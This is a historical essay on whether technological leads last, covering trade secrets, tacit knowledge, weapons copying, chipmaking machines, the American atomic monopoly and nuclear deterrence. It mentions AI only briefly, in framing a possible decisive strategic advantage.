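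Migration complicates the link between early technology and present wealth. In 1500, people in what are now the United States, Canada and Australia had few of the technologies on the list, yet all three countries are now rich. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson found in 2002 that, among Europe's former colonies, those that were more prosperous in 1500 are on average poorer today. They called this a reversal of fortune and attributed it to the institutions that Europeans set up, which were more exploitative where there was a large population to exploit.

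Comin, Easterly and Gong accounted for migration by tracing each country's present inhabitants back to where their ancestors lived in 1500. For Australia, this mostly means using Britain's technology in 1500 instead of Australia's. Early technology predicts present income better when it is matched to people's ancestry in this way than when it is matched to place. But in North America and Australia, the settlers' descendants are rich partly because they hold land that other people lost, and we cannot tell from the correlation how much of their wealth comes from inherited skill and how much from conquest.

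A hundred countries also provide much less than a hundred independent pieces of evidence, because neighboring countries resemble one another in technology, history and income. Morgan Kelly showed in 2019 that many published links between the distant past and the present are no stronger than links between randomly generated maps. Even a real average link allows very large exceptions, such as China, which had most of the listed technologies in 1500 but was one of the poorest countries in the world in 1950.

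### How long followers have had

The Industrial Revolution did not give its first movers a permanent lead, since Japan, South Korea and much of Europe later caught up or came close. None of them needed Britain or the United States to decline first. South Korea's income level rose from about an eighth of Britain's to three-quarters in roughly half a century. China's gap is still wide but has been narrowing for more than 40 years. India started catching up later and has further to go.

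The case for a lasting separation is strongest in the countries that have gained little ground, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Most were colonies until about 1960 and had little control over their own trade, schools or industry, so it is fairer to measure their progress from then than from 1800. By Maddison's estimates, Ghana's income per person in 1960 was slightly higher than South Korea's. Ghana has since had more time than South Korea needed to become rich, but its income per person is still a small fraction of South Korea's. An ordinary delay in copying inventions does not explain this gap, and neither does a lack of access to them, since steam engines, electricity and telephones reached Ghana long ago. The two countries differ in how much they have managed to do with these inventions, and South Korea's record shows that this can change within a lifetime.

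## Trade secrets and know-how that is hard to copy

Countries that industrialized late could usually buy the machines they wanted. But a few techniques were impossible to buy, because the inventors hid how they worked or outsiders lacked the skill to reproduce them.

A secret can get out when one person who knows it leaves. Suppose each person who knows a recipe has a 1 percent chance of selling it each year. The chance that it gets out in a given year is about 10 percent if ten people know it and about 63 percent if 100 people do.

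Tacit knowledge is skill that plans and documents do not convey, so rivals who steal the plans may still lack it. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None had succeeded from published descriptions alone, and all those that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one. The historian Carlo Cipolla gave an older example, the Italian machine for twisting silk thread. An engraving of it appeared in print in 1607, and Oxford's Bodleian Library had a copy by 1620, but England had no successful mill of this kind until John Lombe went to Italy to study the machines about a century later.

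### Silk, porcelain and Greek fire

Some of the best-known monopolies in history depended on secrecy, skill or both.

| Technique | How long the monopoly lasted | What protected it | How it ended | What it brought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese silk | Over 2,000 years, about 600 of them after Romans began buying it | Distance and control of silkworm eggs | Migrants and smugglers took eggs abroad | Export income |
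| Chinese porcelain | About 1,000 years before Europe matched it | Unusual clay and very hot kilns | Experimenters in Saxony found their own recipe | Export income |
| Greek fire | About 500 years | Few people knew the whole process | The Byzantines apparently stopped making it | Defense of Constantinople |
| British cotton-spinning mills | 12 years before a German copy, 19 before an American one | Laws against exporting machines and recruiting artisans | Skilled workers left | Wealth and industrial growth |

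Chinese farmers were raising silkworms by about 2700 BC. According to legend, the empress Leizu discovered silk when a cocoon fell into her tea. There is little evidence for the claim, common in popular histories, that Chinese law punished taking silkworms abroad with death. Romans knew so little about silk that Pliny the Elder thought the Chinese combed it from the leaves of trees.

Silk farming had reached Korea by about 200 BC, probably with Chinese migrants. It later reached Khotan, an oasis kingdom in what is now western China, where people told the pilgrim Xuanzang that a Chinese princess had smuggled the eggs in her headdress. The Byzantine Empire got silkworms around 552. The contemporary historian Procopius wrote that monks brought the eggs to the emperor Justinian. The famous story that the eggs were hidden in a hollow cane comes from a different writer, who credits a Persian. In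 either case, one successful trip was enough to start silk farming, because silkworms multiply.

Porcelain was harder to copy, since Europeans could buy Chinese bowls without learning how to make them. Chinese potters fired a white clay called kaolin with a type of crushed stone at about 1,300°C. Korea learned the technique within a few centuries, and Japan learned it after 1600 from Korean potters whom its army had carried off. The Medici workshops in Florence were making a glassy imitation by 1575. If Europe's attempts to copy porcelain began then, China's lead over Europe lasted about 130 years after those attempts started, out of about 1,000 years in total.

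Augustus the Strong, the ruler of Saxony, finally got real porcelain by imprisoning Johann Friedrich Böttger, an alchemist who had claimed he could make gold. Augustus set him to work with the scientist Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, and by 1708 they had found a recipe by testing clays and furnaces. (Historians disagree about how much credit Tschirnhaus deserves, though legend gives it all to Böttger.) A factory opened at Meissen in 1710 and kept the recipe secret for nine years. A gilder named Christoph Hunger left for Vienna in 1717 and promised to make porcelain there, but he did not know enough. The Viennese succeeded in 1719, after Samuel Stölzel, who understood the clay and the kilns, also moved to Vienna.

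Greek fire was a burning liquid that Byzantine ships sprayed at enemy fleets through bronze tubes. A Byzantine chronicler credits it to Kallinikos, a refugee from Syria who arrived around 672. The weapon helped defeat Arab attacks on Constantinople and a fleet from Rus in 941. The emperor Constantine VII told his son to refuse all foreign requests for it and to claim that an angel had revealed it to the first Christian emperor.

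In 812 the Bulgarians captured 36 of the tubes and a supply of the liquid, but there is no record that they used them. Arab fleets had incendiary weapons of their own, so the Byzantine advantage was never complete. The Byzantines seem not to have used Greek fire when Crusaders attacked Constantinople in 1203 and 1204. They may have lost access to the right crude oil, or the few people who knew the process may have died without passing it on. Nobody knows the exact recipe today, although the historian John Haldon and his colleagues have built a pump that throws burning crude oil more than 10 meters.

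### Britain's bans and Samuel Slater

Britain tried to keep its industrial techniques at home by law. From 1719, anyone who recruited a skilled worker to go abroad risked a fine and prison. In 1774 Parliament banned the export of tools and machines for making cotton and linen cloth. It lifted the restrictions on artisans in 1824 and the last ones on machinery in 1843.

Samuel Slater is the best-known person to have evaded these laws. At 14 he began an apprenticeship under Jedediah Strutt, a partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered spinning machines had started the factory system. Slater spent more than six years in Strutt's mill, where he learned to maintain the machines and manage the mill. In 1789 he sailed for New York without any drawings, disguised as a farm worker according to later accounts.

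Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, already owned spinning machines that local craftsmen had built on Arkwright's principle, but they worked too poorly to be useful. Slater judged them worthless and rebuilt them from memory. According to an early account, his first carding machine, which combs the cotton before spinning, also failed. The cotton rolled up on it because its wire teeth had the wrong bend, and the builders fixed the teeth by beating them with a piece of grindstone. Slater's machines began spinning in December 1790. By the end of 1809, the United States had about 60 cotton mills.

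Slater brought to America, in his head, the knowledge that Brown lacked, but the legend that he carried the whole Industrial Revolution there leaves out Brown's money and the skilled local ironworkers and carpenters he depended on. A German manufacturer had opened a copy of Arkwright's mill near Düsseldorf several years earlier, also with help from someone who had worked with the machines. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, blames spies and entrepreneurs for the failure of England's bans and suggests that whole economies leak far more than AI projects do.

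### Why a lead in one product seldom spreads

None of the three oldest monopolies gave its owners general superiority. While China was the main source of silk, the Han dynasty sent large amounts of it to the Xiongnu, the nomads to its north, to keep them from attacking. The Mongols had conquered all of China by 1279, when no European potter could make porcelain. In 1717 Augustus gave the king of Prussia 600 soldiers in exchange for 151 pieces of Chinese porcelain. Greek fire worked only at short range and in suitable weather, and the Byzantines lost most of their empire while they had it.

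Silk and porcelain earned money, which can buy soldiers and ships. But rivals had other sources of income, and knowing how to raise silkworms does not help anyone make cannons.

Britain's lead was much broader because its skills were more general. Mechanics who could cut accurate gears and rollers for a spinning machine could also help to build steam engines, lathes and locomotives. This also made British technology easier to copy, since the ironworkers of Rhode Island already had many of the skills that Slater needed. Skills that work for only one product are harder for others to learn, but they are of little use for anything else.

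### Whether weapons have become harder to copy

Modern weapons require both specialized skills and a very large industrial base. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this has made the most advanced weapons much harder to imitate than they were a century ago. Copying saves a country time and money only if the country already has the laboratories, factories and trained people to use foreign knowledge, and if that knowledge can spread from one country to another. They think growing complexity has made both conditions harder to meet.

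A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two parts may interfere with each other, so the number of possible problems grows faster than the number of parts. Three hundred parts make about 45,000 pairs, while 300,000 make about 45 billion. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million.

About fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a single defector could take away only a small part of what the team knows. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that stolen designs may also be out of date or leave out how to produce certain materials. Tiny errors, such as an impurity in a turbine blade, can then be catastrophic.

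General industrial skill also helps less than it used to. Rolls-Royce was making excellent aircraft engines within a year of entering the business during the First World War. In the 1980s and 1990s, Japan led the world in many areas of high technology and had built weapons with the United States for decades. Yet its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice as much to produce.

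Gilli and Gilli's main evidence is a comparison of two rising powers. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its naval chief had obstructed research on the turbines that these ships used. Germany still produced comparable ships within three to five years, and at the Battle of Jutland in 1916 the two fleets shot about equally well.

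China began work on a rival to the American F-22 stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters, and it obtained the wreck of an F-117 shot down over Serbia. Russia had also helped it with older fighters. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, after about twenty years, roughly as long as the F-22 had taken. Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 clearly inferior, mainly because of its engines, and its estimated price was only $23 million to $43 million below the F-22's $143 million.

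A material code-named Fogbank is a cleaner test of tacit knowledge because the United States struggled to reproduce its own invention. It made Fogbank for nuclear warheads in the 1980s but kept few records, and most of the experts later left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million. Gilli and Gilli also cite an estimate that restarting F-22 production would cost $10 billion, but that is weaker evidence because a closed production line also loses tools and suppliers.

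### Objections to the argument

The political scientist Robert Farley replied in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that many important weapons are much easier to master than a stealth fighter, and that whether a country gets cruise missiles, or even nuclear weapons, depends largely on whether it chooses to. Farley also considered the *Dreadnought* a poor comparison because it mostly recombined existing technology. Its modern equivalent might be precision-guided weapons, which China has copied more successfully.

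Andrea and Mauro Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the *Dreadnought* was the most complex weapon of its day and used several very new components, and that the F-22 also built on earlier aircraft. This makes the comparison fairer but does not answer the point about missiles, so their argument applies to the most complex weapons rather than to military technology in general.

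Farley's other complaint was that they left out export controls and the legal arms trade. One of their own examples shows why this matters, because much of what had looked like missing skill could be bought. A spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union illegally bought suitable machines from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, and American officials later blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines.

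Germany also started fairly close to Britain in income per person, while China started far behind the United States. China's slower progress may therefore be partly due to poverty rather than the complexity of fighter jets. Gilli and Gilli regard China as the easier case because its economy grew quickly and it had a lot of access to foreign technology, but growth from a low base does not immediately produce experienced engineers.

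China has made progress since Gilli and Gilli wrote. In 2019 its most advanced fighter engines were still exploding in ground tests. A J-20 with Chinese engines appeared in public in 2021, according to Li (2026), in *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A*, and a commentator on state television now says the engines allow sustained supersonic flight. The improved J-20A flew in a rehearsal for the Zhuhai airshow on December 4, 2026, and Newdick (2026), in *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, says the fleet is growing quickly. This progress fits Gilli and Gilli's more cautious claim that copying had become slow and expensive, not impossible, but it doesn't prove that China's engines equal America's.

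### Jet engines for airliners

A handful of Western companies make nearly all the engines for large airliners. Any customer can take one of these engines apart, so secrecy alone cannot explain the companies' position. The blades behind the combustion chamber work in gas hotter than their melting point. They survive because each is carefully grown as a single metal crystal, with tiny cooling channels and a heat-resistant coating. An engineer can measure all of these features in a finished blade without learning how to make thousands of blades reliably.

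China's C919 airliner, in commercial service since 2023, still flies with engines from CFM, a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. The United States briefly stopped exporting these engines to China during a trade dispute in 2025. *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026) relays a report that the domestic replacement, the CJ-1000A, has passed most of its certification tests and may be approved in 2027 or 2028. Engineers must then test it on the C919 and have the modified aircraft certified. Analysts cited in *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine* (Kok, 2026) expect mass production only around 2030.

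The CJ-1000A is meant to burn 7 percent less fuel than the CFM engine. Even if it does, airlines will judge it on how long it runs between repairs, which nobody can know until it has spent years in service.

### Machines that print chips

Only the Dutch company ASML makes commercial extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips. A laser in each machine hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a plasma that emits EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but chipmakers did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019.

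Several countries share the monopoly. ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, and makes the light source in California. Because the light source is made there, the United States has a say in who can buy the machines, and China has never been allowed to buy one.

China has therefore tried to build its own. A prototype completed in Shenzhen in early 2025 generated EUV light but had not produced working chips by that December, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). Its builders reportedly reverse-engineered older ASML equipment and hoped to begin mass production by 2028, but experts in The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) considered that highly unlikely.

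In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, presented a separate EUV light source. It produces 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, while ASML needed about 250 watts for mass production. The company promises a commercial version in three to five years. Experts cited in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubt China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. They suggest such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and weaken support for export controls.

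China is closer to catching up in the previous generation of machines, which use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that China planned to make about five advanced DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with ASML's 130 a year. But China has not replaced every foreign part. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the leading Chinese machine uses lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

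ASML's EUV monopoly is recent. The first commercial chips made with EUV came out only seven years ago, and ASML itself took 18 years to get from a working prototype to those chips. The export ban also gives China a stronger reason to copy the machines, because it can't buy them.

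## Weapons leads and the American atomic monopoly

Rival navies copied the decisive warships of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries much faster than China has copied jet engines or EUV machines. Each new type of warship made older fleets nearly useless, but none gave its inventor more than a few years' lead.

France launched the first ocean-going ironclad, *Gloire*, in 1859. Its armor could stop the explosive shells that tore wooden ships apart, so Britain's much larger wooden fleet lost most of its value. Thirteen months later Britain launched HMS *Warrior*, which was bigger and faster and had an iron hull as well as iron armor. In the American Civil War, a similar lead lasted one day. On March 8, 1862, the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two wooden Union warships. The Union ironclad *Monitor* arrived that night and fought *Virginia* to a draw the next morning.

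HMS *Dreadnought* had ten heavy guns, while most earlier battleships had four. Other countries were already moving toward this design. Japan had begun the same kind of battleship five months before Britain did, though it ran short of heavy guns. Germany soon caught up. The new design also reduced Britain's existing lead, because its many older battleships were now of little value. By 1914 Britain had roughly three modern battleships for every two German ones.

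### Six Cold War races

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important, and estimates how long the slower side took to match the faster one.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission (atomic) bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
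| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom calls these figures very approximate, and several depend on what counts as having the technology. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the American test, according to a CIA history quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. But most of that weapon's energy came from fission. The 36-month gap apparently runs to November 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb. For missiles, which country led depends on the definition. The Soviet Union flew one first, but the United States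 had them ready for use slightly earlier.

The lags are between one month and five years by any of these definitions. Bostrom notes that the slower side often had help from spies and published information, and that a successful test by one side proves to the other that the technology is feasible.

### The American arsenal

The atomic bomb was by far the largest jump of the six, and the United States had just won a world war. According to Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, the country had 6 bombs in 1945, 11 in 1946, 32 in 1947, 110 in 1948 and 235 in 1949. Official figures released later are lower, with 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. In April 1947 the stockpile probably held enough parts for seven bombs, but none was fully assembled.

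Hardly anyone knew these numbers. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). The secrecy may have helped the United States by making its arsenal look larger than it was.

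The bombs were also hard to use. According to the historian David Rosenberg, each one weighed about 10,000 pounds and took 39 men more than two days to assemble. Through 1948 the Air Force had only about thirty B-29 bombers that could carry them, all based in New Mexico. These planes needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet cities and return. In January 1949 the head of the bomber force, Curtis LeMay, ordered a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, and not one crew completed it as planned.

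Air Force planners had worked out how many bombs they wanted within weeks of Japan's surrender. Their minimum plan allowed 39 bombs for 15 Soviet cities, 10 for enemy bases and 10 for cutting routes such as the Suez Canal. They assumed that only 48 percent of the bombs would work and reach their targets, so they needed

(39 + 10 + 10) ÷ 0.48 ≈ 123 bombs.

A fuller plan for 66 cities needed 466 bombs. General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, called the numbers excessive because one bomb would ruin most cities. Even with one successful bomb per city, the two plans would have needed about 73 and 179 bombs. By the official figures, the United States did not have enough for the smaller plan until after the middle of 1948.

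### Spies, uranium and bad forecasts

Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945. Soviet agents in the Manhattan Project had already sent him detailed descriptions of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was nearly a copy of it. As soon as the device exploded, on August 29, 1949, the secret-police chief Lavrenti Beria telephoned an observer who had seen American tests and shouted, "Did it look like the American one?", according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*.

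Most historians think that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The second Soviet test, in September 1951, supports this estimate. The bomb was a Soviet design and yielded 38 kilotons, compared with about 22 for the first, which was a copy of the American bomb. Soviet scientists could therefore probably have tested a bomb by 1951 without copying the American one, although spying may have helped with the second design too.

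Spies could not supply uranium, which was the greater obstacle. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, says that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known supply. The Soviet Union had to search for its own and often used ore that was only 1 or 2 percent uranium. Even with the stolen plans, the Soviet Union took about four years to build a bomb, because it still needed mines, reactors and chemical plants. Gordin notes that no later country has built one faster than the Manhattan Project, which took three and a half years.

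Most American forecasters still expected the work to take longer than it did.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | About 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 or later |
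| CIA | August 24, 1949 | Mid-1953 most likely |

People with more access to secrets tended to give later dates for a Soviet bomb. Groves knew about the uranium monopoly and had a low opinion of Soviet industry. He did not allow for Stalin's willingness to take machinery from occupied countries and to put the bomb ahead of an impoverished population's needs. Other forecasters kept saying "five years" as the years passed, without specifying whether they meant a first test, a stockpile or a way to reach American cities.

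The CIA had evidence that should have changed its forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, who reported shipments to the Soviet Union of 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was refining uranium, and it was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts instead trusted prewar geological surveys, which implied that the Soviet Union didn't have the ore. Five days before the Soviet test, they repeated their forecast of mid-1953.

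### Proposals to make the lead permanent

Anyone who believed Groves's forecast had little reason to hurry. Some who expected a shorter monopoly wanted to use it before it ended. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued that a war fought after both sides had the bomb would be ruinous, while one fought sooner might be short. He concluded that the West should demand that the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, and go to war if it refused. In late 1947 he still thought the Soviet Union would probably give way.

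Historians disagree about whether to call this preventive war. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) finds that Russell never publicly called for an unconditional attack, and that from 1945 to 1947 he expected an ultimatum to succeed without fighting. But in a private letter of May 1948, Russell endorsed a threat of war and added, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* (Blitz) also describes the policy as a conditional threat meant to prevent war. Russell did not always make this distinction. When an interviewer asked in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it", according to The Spectator (1996).

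The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped create game theory and shape American nuclear strategy, supported a first strike on the Soviet Union. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless Soviet forces withdrew from Berlin and eastern Germany.

Bostrom writes that to keep its atomic monopoly permanently, the United States would have had to build bombs as fast as possible, then threaten to destroy the industry of any country that began a nuclear program, and carry out the threat if necessary. He thinks it may have had, or been able to achieve, a decisive military advantage during the monopoly and for some time afterward.

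### Whether threats or an attack would have worked

The threat alone does not seem to have frightened Stalin much. In September 1945 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, went to a conference in London hoping the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, but the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded almost nothing. In 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin even though only the United States had the bomb. The monopoly may have had more influence right after Hiroshima. The Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb* argues that it gave Truman the upper hand as he tried to limit Soviet gains in Asia, and Stalin did drop a plan to land troops in northern Japan, though that was a much smaller concession than giving up a weapons program would have been.

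American officers doubted that an attack would be decisive. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It did not expect the Soviet government to surrender or its army to lose the ability to advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East. The Soviet Union had just won a war in which about 27 million of its people died. A participant in Grace's reading group argued that a country that had recovered from losing so much territory, industry and manpower in 1941 and 1942 would not collapse after losing a few cities.

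The Soviet army in eastern Europe was therefore a deterrent before Stalin had any bombs. The United States had cut its forces from about 12 million in 1945 to 1.5 million in 1947. American planners did not think they could hold the continent, though they probably overestimated Soviet strength, since many Soviet divisions were far below full size. The newspaper report *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes* describes a lecture in Amsterdam in which Russell warned that in a war between two nuclear powers, Soviet troops would occupy western Europe and America would then bomb it.

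An attack meant to preserve the monopoly also had to destroy the Soviet nuclear program, and the United States knew too little about the program to do that. Gordin says the United States had no agents in the Soviet Union. According to the National Security Archive, a network for detecting foreign atomic tests was operating routinely only by the spring of 1949. Even after a successful attack, the United States would have had to occupy or inspect a huge, hostile country indefinitely, and do the same wherever else a program appeared.

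Despite these obstacles, the bomb might still have given its owner control of the world. The arsenal was small partly because the United States did not try very hard to enlarge it. Tests in the spring of 1948 produced a design that got 75 percent more explosive power from the same material, and production soon rose sharply. American superiority also outlasted the monopoly. In 1953 the United States had 1,436 warheads and the Soviet Union 120, according to CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. Soviet bombers of the time could reach most of the United States only on one-way flights. An American attack in 1953 would have done far more damage than one in 1948, though Western Europe would still have been exposed.

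American leaders also did not want such a war. In 1948 Truman told his advisers that the bomb was not an ordinary weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. NSC-68, a secret policy review of 1950, rejected a surprise attack because many Americans would find it repugnant and it probably would not make Moscow surrender. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war for peace, and the government disowned the speech. Truman then said on the radio that Americans did not believe in preventive war.

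We cannot tell how much this restraint was moral and how much it came from doubt that an attack would succeed. Bostrom points out that states rarely gamble everything for a chance of gaining much more, even when the odds are good. A rival may not trust such caution to last. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the current American lead in AI to the atomic monopoly and warns that China might act first if it doubts that the United States will be as restrained as it was in the 1940s.

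### The Baruch Plan

The United States also tried to end the race by agreement. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told Truman in September 1945 that whether the Soviet Union took four years or twenty to build a bomb mattered less than whether it would be a willing partner by then. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international agency would control uranium mines and all dangerous nuclear facilities and have the right to inspect every country. The permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto over the punishment of violators. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs.

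The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with countries banning and destroying atomic weapons before negotiating controls. It also insisted on keeping its veto, because the United States and its allies could easily outvote it. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further without Soviet agreement.

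The order of steps mattered because American scientists already knew how to make bombs and Soviet scientists did not. If the plan had collapsed after a few years, the Americans could have started making bombs again within months. The Soviets would still have had to learn how, and inspectors would have seen their factories. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have given up its bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet program had stopped. Stalin had begun that program ten months before Baruch spoke, so he might not have accepted any plan that ended it.

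### Catching up enough to deter

The Soviet arsenal did not match the American one in size until the late 1970s, but the United States had lost any realistic chance of dominating the Soviet Union long before that. To deter an attack on itself, a state needs only a force that can survive an enemy's first strike and do unacceptable damage in return, however many weapons the enemy has. Preble and Ruiz (2026) call this sufficiency in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*.

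A simple calculation shows why a small force can be enough. Suppose a state has n warheads, and each has a chance p of surviving a first strike and then reaching a city. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Warheads | If each has a 10% chance | If each has a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 87% |

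The size of the leader's arsenal matters only if it lowers p. Once the leader has enough weapons to hit every target it can find, building thousands more does little. The assumption of independence is the weak point of the calculation, because an attacker who knows where every missile is might destroy them all at once. Nuclear states therefore put missiles on submarines or on trucks that keep moving.

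In 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States had 27,387 warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,322, and its lead was even larger in weapons that could reach the other country. President Kennedy still compromised. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and in return he promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Preble and Ruiz conclude from this and other crises that leaders did not find nuclear superiority useful.

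Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist who defends the pursuit of nuclear superiority, replies that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can take more risks in a crisis. In a 2013 study he found that the side with more warheads achieved its aims 54 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the side with fewer. But he studied few crises, and the stronger side often had other advantages, such as larger conventional forces. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found in the same year that nuclear states were no better than others at forcing concessions through threats. Even if Kroenig is right that superiority helps a state win more disputes, that is far from letting it dominate a rival.

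Smaller nuclear states settled for much smaller arsenals. In 1964, France had four warheads and China had one, while the United States had 31,056. French strategists wanted only enough weapons to do more damage to the Soviet Union than conquering France would be worth. For decades, China had only about twenty missiles that could reach the mainland United States. Neither country tried to match the superpowers, and neither suffered a nuclear attack.

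A follower is most vulnerable to attack while it is still building its first weapons. American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964 and sounded out Moscow about joint action, but decided against it. Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished reactor in 1981. North Korea avoided such an attack partly because its artillery could hit Seoul, much as the Soviet army had threatened Western Europe in the 1940s.

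Deterrence is therefore easier to achieve than equality, but it protects much less. A state that can retaliate may still be poorer than its rival, lose to it in economic competition and be unable to defend its allies. Preble and Ruiz limit their claim to attacks on a state's homeland, because a threat to risk one's own cities for an ally is much harder to believe.

The leader can also make it harder for rivals to catch up enough to deter it. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that more accurate American missiles and the decay of Russia's forces might soon let the United States destroy Russia's whole arsenal in a first strike. Russia has since modernized its forces. China, which kept a few hundred warheads or fewer for half a century, now has more than 600.

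## Incompatible technical approaches as a barrier between groups

Soviet engineers could use the stolen plans for the American atomic bomb because they were building the same kind of device from the same materials. If two groups' technologies differ enough, one group may gain little from the other's discoveries even after learning about them. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that this would happen with AI, and that improvements would therefore stay with whoever made them.

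### Three levels of incompatibility

Two technologies can be incompatible because their parts do not fit, as when a railway car's wheels are too far apart for another company's track. Their interfaces can also fail to connect, so that two systems that each work well cannot exchange electricity, messages or programs. The deepest incompatibility is in knowledge, when engineers who study one technology learn nothing that would improve the other.

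Incompatible technical approaches can stop a follower from learning from the leader only if the leader's knowledge doesn't carry over to the follower's approach. Suppose a leader finds ten useful ideas a year and ignores everyone else's, while a follower finds five different ones. The follower keeps pace if it can also use at least half of the leader's ideas. If only the parts are incompatible, the follower must pay to make its own versions, but it can still use nearly all the ideas. If none of the knowledge carries over, the lead grows by five ideas every year.

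Mismatched interfaces can still slow learning indirectly, because people who cannot use the leader's products have fewer chances to study them.

### Railway gauges

A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails. North American companies widely used six gauges in the fifty years after 1830, according to *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*. By the mid-1860s, the eastern half of the continent had nine regions between which trains could seldom pass.

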